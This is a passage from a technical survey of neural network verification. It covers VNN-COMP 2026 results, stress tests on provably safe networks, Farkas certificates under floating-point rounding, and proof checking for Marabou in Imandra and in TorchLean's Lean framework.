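The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The regions allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. But no tool settled more than 38 of the 60 questions about the far smaller networks with certified training. Konstantin Kaulen chose these questions by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and included 18 on which it had timed out after 1,000 seconds. If anything, this selection should have helped the other tools.

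### Compared with 2025

Year-on-year totals are a weak measure of progress because the benchmarks change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 97.9 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 97.7 per cent in 2026. It settled 3,164 questions in 2026, up from 2,575 in 2025, but the 2026 track had eight more benchmarks and a revised rule for accepting counterexamples.

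NeuralSAT came second in 2025 with 89 per cent of the maximum score and fourth in 2026 with 72 per cent, although both years' reports list the same version of its code. Unless that listing is out of date, the drop comes from new benchmarks, rules and competitors.

### What splitting adds

SuperSimple, the tool from the opening comparison, makes it possible to estimate how much splitting contributes. Kaulen wrote it as a baseline for the competition. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" instead of splitting if neither bound is good enough.

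| Benchmark | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 | 29 | 29 |
| Small image classifiers, short time limit | 25 | 21 | 127 | 126 |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 50 | 31 | 50 | 34 |
| Aircraft advisories | 139 | 54 | 47 | 38 |
| Sentence classifiers | 418 | 161 | 662 | 662 |
| Certified training | 27 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
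| TinyImageNet classifier | 139 | 0 | 38 | 35 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 14 | 11 | 45 | 0 |

SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN differ in more than splitting. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, for small networks, mixed-integer programming. TinyImageNet and two other image benchmarks exclude questions that a CROWN-style bound could settle, so SuperSimple had little chance of proving anything there. It settled nothing on seven more benchmarks, possibly for technical reasons. Leaving out these ten benchmarks raises its share of α,β-CROWN's proofs from 27 to 41 per cent, so the first bound still yields fewer than half of them. Competition questions are deliberately harder than average, and the share could be much higher in ordinary use.

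For the malware classifiers, the first bound was nearly always enough. α,β-CROWN typically needed less than half a second for these proofs, and most other tools also completed them. The exception took α,β-CROWN 35.1 seconds and Vibecheck 42.7 seconds, and no other tool finished it. SuperSimple was slow despite its simplicity, taking about 20 seconds per proof on its machine.

PGD does almost as well as the full verifier at finding counterexamples, except when they are deliberately hidden. In the 2026 version of *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark of planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found 45, PyRAT (third overall) found seven, and SuperSimple found none.

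### The exact solver as a last resort

In *FocusBranch* (2026), splitting and bound propagation settled 92.6 per cent of the 2,799 verified questions without a mixed-integer solver. Each question concerned a region containing every image that differs from the original in at most three to six pixels. Such a region is not convex, because the average of two of its images can differ from the original in more pixels. The verifier calls the solver only on cases that it can neither divide further nor settle with bounds. It used the solver for 4.5 per cent of the verified questions about convolutional networks and 9.5 per cent of those about fully connected ones. These figures exclude the questions that *FocusBranch* failed to verify, which may include many that needed the solver most.

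Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds to identify the stable neurons, then gave each image to a mixed-integer solver. They could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because robust training had left most of those neurons stable. On a network with only 200 hidden neurons but no robust training, the solver that Salman and colleagues used in 2019 left many images undecided after an hour each. Today's tools still use mixed-integer programming, but they rely mostly on bounds that a GPU can compute for thousands of cases at once.

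### Networks built to be safe

If every verifier times out on a question, the competition cannot establish whether the property is true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* by constructing networks for which the property is guaranteed to hold. They built 225 test cases in nine ways and gave each of five verifiers 600 seconds per case.

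Two of the constructions use arguments that are familiar from simpler examples. In the first, the margin function is

f(x) = minₚ max(0, zₚ(x), zₚ′(x)),

where zₚ and zₚ′ are affine and always add up to 2γ, for some γ > 0 that may depend on p. Both neurons in a pair are unstable, but they cannot be off together, because their average is γ. This is a min-max form, and one equal-weight average per pair proves f > 0. The verifiers, however, receive an ordinary ReLU network in which this structure is hard to see.

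The second construction averages many terms of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c, and adds a positive constant. Each term is nonnegative because ReLU never decreases. The ramp example is this construction with a single term, where s = x, b = 0, c = −1/2 and the constant is 1/8. Relaxing each ReLU separately with a triangle is loose for the same reason as in that example, and the error occurs thousands of times in the largest of these networks.

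The table covers the six constructions that use fully connected or convolutional networks. A dash means that the tool could not read the networks.

| Why the network is safe | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons cannot both be off | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Each term is a nonnegative difference | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
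| Radius is below the exact distance | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Margin is concave and positive at every corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Every layer shrinks changes to the input | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First layers are constant on the region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

Over all 225 cases, α,β-CROWN proved 193, NeuralSAT 188 and PyRAT 160. But on the 168 cases in the table, they proved 142, 142 and 143. The differences come almost entirely from the other 57 cases, which use attention layers or polynomial activations.

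Three tools also reported counterexamples that do not exist (five from Marabou, two from NeuralSAT and one from nnenum). Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these to numerical tolerances. In a separate test with unsafe networks, they found a programming error in one verifier that could produce false proofs. When a property could fail in several ways, the verifier returned the result for the last one it checked, even if it had already found a violation. Its developers have since fixed the error.

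Some "safe" labels are less certain than others. The exact distances come from a mixed-integer solver with its own tolerances, and some test regions extend beyond 99.9 per cent of the computed distance. For the 22 polynomial networks, the evidence is that an optimiser failed to find the decision boundary from 50 starting points, which does not prove that the regions are safe.

The hardware may also have affected the ranking. Troxell and colleagues ran everything on a server with 32 processor cores, whereas α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT had used GPUs in the competition. On oval21, an older set of 30 questions about convolutional image classifiers, Marabou settled 20, NeuralSAT 18 and α,β-CROWN 15. On 90 questions about digit classifiers, PyRAT led with 47, and α,β-CROWN settled 41.

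### Which conditions favour each approach

The size of the input region can matter more than the size of the network. One competition benchmark tests whether an image classifier keeps its answer when a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny angle. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 questions, most of them in less than a second, and seven other tools proved at least 90. Another benchmark tests a controller's stability over ring-shaped sets of states. Ladner and colleagues list its network as having only 275 parameters and six inputs, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of its 68 true properties. Most neurons are stable over a tiny region, so a single pass of bound propagation can be nearly exact, whereas a verifier usually has to split when the region is large.

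When a network has few inputs, exact methods can split the input region itself, which is why the leading tools can settle every question about the aircraft and lattice networks. The first bound alone proves only 54 of the 139 true aircraft properties. With thousands of inputs, halving the range of one input at a time achieves little, so the verifier must split neurons instead. The amount of computation then depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose their bounds are, both of which tend to grow with depth. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Marabou with BaBSR solved 370 of 500 questions for digit networks with two layers of 256 neurons, 281 with four layers and 248 with six. Changing the branching rule had a smaller effect, altering the number solved by at most 38 for any of these networks.

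The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons by mixing original networks with versions rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all of them. But difficulty does not depend only on the number of unstable neurons. Troxell and colleagues found that the unstable fraction had little effect on timeouts when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs. But they point to seven properties in oval21 where sensitivity was spread over more than 1,000 inputs, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each one.

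Which method is worth running depends on how the network was trained. After certified training, bound propagation alone decides many more images, and those it leaves undecided can be hard even for an exact solver. After ordinary training, the initial bound from propagation is often tight enough to prove anything only over very small regions, so an exact method is needed, provided the network is small enough for it to finish.

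Regions that almost touch the decision boundary are difficult for any method that relies on loose bounds, because even a small error hides a positive minimum. In the stress test, NeuralSAT and nnenum did best on these cases, proving 27 and 24 of the 31, while α,β-CROWN proved 19. Both leading tools can call a linear programming solver, which may explain their advantage, but Marabou also uses linear programming and proved only 19. The networks had at most 100 neurons per layer, and the same approach may not work on larger ones.

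## Can a Farkas certificate be trusted when computers round numbers?

A Farkas certificate that passes a check in exact arithmetic is a proof, even if the solver that found it rounds numbers or contains bugs. But the proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers. The software that runs the network rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function, whose output can have a different sign for the same input.

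A "proved" answer can therefore be wrong for three reasons:

- the solver has a bug, like the one Troxell and colleagues found in a verifier that could overlook a violation it had already detected;
- rounding inside the solver makes the multipliers or bounds slightly wrong;
- the answer is right for the real-number network but not for the network that runs.

An independent check of the multipliers catches bugs and rounding errors in the solver, because it does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers. The check cannot detect a difference between the two networks.

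### What rounding does to a certificate

The polyhedron in the earlier worked example has the inequalities x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Multipliers 2/5 and 1/5 on the first two prove that ℓ(x) = 3 − x₁ − x₂ is at least 1/5. Suppose a solver returns 0.399 instead of 2/5. (Real rounding errors are much smaller, but this one keeps the numbers readable.) The identity becomes

ℓ(x) = 0.399(4 − x₁ − 2x₂) + 0.2(6 − 3x₁ − x₂) + 0.204 − 0.001x₁ − 0.002x₂.

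With the exact multipliers, the last two terms would cancel. Here they remain, so c + Aᵀλ = 0 fails and these multipliers are not a Farkas certificate. A program that ignores the leftover terms would report a lower bound of 0.204, although ℓ is only 0.2 at the corner (8/5, 6/5). This small error can produce a false proof. The function 2.798 − x₁ − x₂ has a minimum of −0.002, but the same program would report a bound of +0.002 and declare the function nonnegative.

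We can repair the certificate with bounds on the variables. Both x₁ and x₂ are at most 2 on this polyhedron, so the leftover terms are at least −0.006, which gives ℓ ≥ 0.198. This is the same as adding the valid inequalities x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 with multipliers 0.001 and 0.002, which makes the variable terms cancel exactly. For 2.798 − x₁ − x₂, the repaired bound is −0.004, so we correctly answer "unknown". If rounding makes a multiplier slightly negative, we can set it to zero and repair the result in the same way.

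The repair works well only if the bounds are reasonably tight. If we knew only that x₁ and x₂ were at most 1,000, the leftover terms could subtract as much as 3, and the bound on ℓ would fall to −2.796. The repair also fails when the true minimum is exactly zero. For 2.8 − x₁ − x₂, for example, it gives a bound of −0.002. We can then use the solver's answer only to see which multipliers are positive, and compute those exactly. Solving λ₁ + 3λ₂ = 1 and 2λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 gives 2/5 and 1/5 again, and the bound is 0. But for a large network, the exact fractions can have very many digits.

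Bound propagation includes a similar repair, because it ends by minimising the remaining affine function over the input region. Rounding errors during the pass can still make the bound invalid, but a program can control them by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### Proofs from Marabou

When *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* appeared in 2022, its authors knew of no other neural network verifier that could produce a proof for others to check. They added this ability to Marabou, which represents a question by linear equations and by lower and upper bounds on every variable, including the input z and output h of each neuron. At each leaf of the search tree, the proof contains a vector with one weight per equation. The weights can have either sign, and they combine the equations into a single one,

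c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0.

The checker finds the largest possible value of the left side by using each variable's upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if its coefficient is negative. If this maximum is negative, no values within the bounds can satisfy the equation, so the leaf contains no counterexample. This is the infeasibility form of Farkas' lemma, with the coefficients cᵢ supplying the multipliers for the bounds. The check doesn't require any terms to cancel exactly, so it already includes the repair described above.

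In the paper's example, the network computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), z₂ = −2h₁ and y = h₂ = ReLU(z₂). The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is in [2, 3] and x₂ is in [−1, 1]. The proof tree has three leaves.

| Neurons | Combined equation | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| first off | −x₁ + x₂ + z₁ = 0 | the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| first on, second off | none needed | h₂ = 0, but y = h₂ must be at least 0.25 |
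| both on | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0 | the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

The last equation uses the weight −2 on x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0. If rounding changed this weight to −1.99, the combined equation would be −1.99x₁ + 1.99x₂ − 0.01z₁ − z₂ = 0. Its left side is at most −1.99, because z₁ ≥ 0 on this branch, so the vector still proves that the leaf is empty.

Marabou tightens bounds thousands of times during a search, so storing a proof of every step would take too much memory. Instead, it keeps two vectors for each variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive its bound directly from the bounds that the question and the splits impose. Whenever Marabou improves a bound, it updates that bound's vector.

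Some deductions also depend on the ReLU. For example, if z ≤ 0, then h = 0, although the linear inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z do not imply this. Marabou records such a step as a lemma containing the vector that proves z ≤ 0 and the name of the rule that leads to h = 0. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list and confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron in the network.

The tests covered four properties of each of the 45 aircraft-advisory networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 properties were true, and its proofs totalled more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the 113 proofs and rejected 77 leaves in the other 16, or about one in 19,000 of all leaves. The researchers then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints whose arithmetic is more reliable. It confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf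 that none contained a counterexample, so Marabou's conclusions about those leaves were right even though its vectors were wrong.

Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7 per cent to the running time, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search. The 5.7 per cent does not include any slowdown from switching off the bound-tightening methods for which Marabou could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also begin only after Marabou has simplified the question, so a bug in that step could lead the checker to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

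### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's checker is much simpler than Marabou, but it could still have errors because it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language combined with a theorem prover. Imandra can both run the checker's code and prove properties of it, and it uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors.

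They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the constraints at the root have no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it needs only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. At a split, any solution of the parent's constraints also satisfies the constraints of at least one child, so if neither child has a solution, neither does the parent.

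Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 proofs for two small networks, and it accepted all of them. One network predicts collisions between vehicles on curved paths and has 137 ReLUs, while the other steers a robot and has 32. The checker took about 25 seconds per proof, between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as Marabou took to solve the question and check its own proof. The C++ checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are convenient in proofs but slow to search.

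These tests were easier than those on the aircraft networks. They included only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and Marabou ran without the lemmas that depend on ReLU rules. Desmartin and colleagues consider these lemmas essential for larger networks. The new checker can process them, but the researchers had not yet proved that part of the checker correct. They also had not proved that the constraints at the root match the original network and specification.

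### Making proofs smaller

Proof size is a practical obstacle. For the aircraft networks, the average proof contains about 302,000 vectors, counting leaves and lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the lemmas are unnecessary, because Marabou records every bound it derives but later uses only some.

Their method traces each leaf's proof back through the lemmas the check uses, much as PICID does when it builds conflict clauses. It then deletes any lemma it never reached.

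Even a lemma that the check uses may be unnecessary. In one example, the left side of the combined equation is at most −2, partly because a lemma lowered the upper bound on a variable from 1 to 0. That variable has coefficient 1, so without the lemma the left side could be as large as −1. This is still negative, so the method drops the lemma. Such deletions reduce the margin that protects a certificate against rounding errors, so shortening a proof this way makes it less robust.

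The table shows average results for a version that first tries to drop the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 302,021 | 53,145 | −88% | +8% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,493 | −80% | +20% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | −29% | −1% |
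| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | −84% | +8% |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | −78% | +10% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | −66% | +7% |

Proofs shrank by 37 to 82 per cent. Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more of the 180 aircraft questions with 16 gigabytes of memory. Without minimisation, it proved 82 properties and ran out of memory on 57 questions. When it deleted only the lemmas that no leaf used, it proved 107 properties and never ran out of memory. The more thorough version in the table did less well than this, proving 96 properties and running out of memory on 20 questions.

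Minimisation makes a proof less work to check but does not extend what the proof covers. Isac and colleagues used Marabou's original C++ checker, and extending the Imandra checker to cover the ReLU lemmas was still future work.

### Exact fractions

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, December 2025) proposes that verifiers export all multipliers as exact fractions. One checker tests whether the multipliers prove that a polyhedron is empty, and another tests whether they prove that an inequality follows from others. Both checkers need only multiplication, addition and comparison. The solver can use floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, as long as it converts them to fractions that pass the check. The paper also proves that an empty polyhedron in d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities define the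 polyhedron.

The proposal consists of theorems, pseudocode and examples worked by hand. Gokavarapu reports no implementation and no tests on trained networks, so it is unclear how long the fractions would become or how much time the checks would take.

One of the examples shows why a certificate should go through a program. It concerns the inequalities

x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, z₁ ≤ x₁/4, z₂ ≤ x₂/4 and z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12,

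where z₁ and z₂ are neuron outputs. The system has no solution, because the first four inequalities limit z₁ + z₂ to 1/2. The paper gives the multipliers (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and states that the checker accepts them. But the weighted sum still contains −x₁/4 − x₂/4, so the checker in the pseudocode would reject it. Using x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 to remove these terms gives the correct multipliers, (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1), and the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12. The mistake is easy to repair, and the conclusion was right all along, much like the 77 rejected leaves from Marabou.

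### Checking bound propagation in Lean

Marabou's proofs do not cover the bound-propagation methods that the fastest verifiers rely on. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses these methods with a framework for defining, running and verifying networks in the proof language Lean. An outside program such as α,β-CROWN can supply a certificate that lists each neuron's range, the linear bounds, the slopes α and any neurons fixed as on or off. A checker in Lean then repeats each step of the calculation and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree.

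Of 30 properties of digit classifiers, the Lean checks proved six with CROWN-style bounds and none with interval bounds. An outside program running α-CROWN found bounds tight enough to prove 13, but these results had not been checked in Lean. The framework cannot reproduce the results of the leading verifiers because it does not yet include the full α,β-CROWN search with its case splits.

Even the six checked results depend on an assumption about rounding. For speed, the checker used the computer's built-in floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, cannot verify calculations with these numbers. TorchLean also contains an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic whose calculations the kernel can verify, but it is very slow. In one experiment, refining a controller with this model took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

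TorchLean's main contribution is to make such assumptions explicit. George and colleagues treat GPU code and the programs that convert networks between file formats as outside the proof. Conversion errors can be hard to notice. For example, if a converter pads the edges of an image differently from the original software, a verifier can produce a valid proof about the wrong network.

### The network that actually runs

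Suppose a network's margin is f = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 1/2, and on some input h₁ = h₃ = 100,000,000 and h₂ = 1. In exact arithmetic, f = 1/2. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 8 apart, so a program that adds h₁ and h₂ first rounds the sum back to 100,000,000 and ends with f = −1/2. A program that subtracts h₃ from h₁ first gets the correct answer, so the order of operations changes which class the input is put in.

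Training is unlikely to produce values like these, but someone who wants to hide a fault could choose them. George and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used numerical errors to refute claims that networks were robust. They also cite the 2025 paper by Szász and colleagues, who argue that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network without being sound for the deployed one. Exact Farkas multipliers cannot prevent this, because the inequalities they combine describe the real-number network.

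One solution is to prove a stronger property. If rounding can change f by at most η anywhere in X, then proving f ≥ η for the real-number network guarantees that the computed margin is nonnegative. A reliable η is hard to find because rounding errors accumulate through the layers and depend on the order of operations, which can vary from run to run on a GPU. TorchLean includes theorems that combine the errors of individual operations into a bound for a whole network, but applying them to a deployed system also requires knowing that the hardware and its libraries behave as modelled. Isac and colleagues describe modelling specific implementations as an open challenge for the whole field.

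Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted points that violated the specification's constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the minimum of f is 0.00005 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The property f ≥ 0 is true, but the point where f = 0.00005 would count as a counterexample. One tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

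Ladner and colleagues changed this rule for 2026. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software package ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise another tool that returned "proved".

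The reference run still uses floating-point arithmetic. In principle, a tool could correctly prove a property of the real-number network and lose 150 points because the reference software computes a negative margin at some input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that points extremely close to the decision boundary may be classified differently depending on how the software carries out the calculation. Fixing the version of the reference software makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but another implementation could still decide these cases differently.
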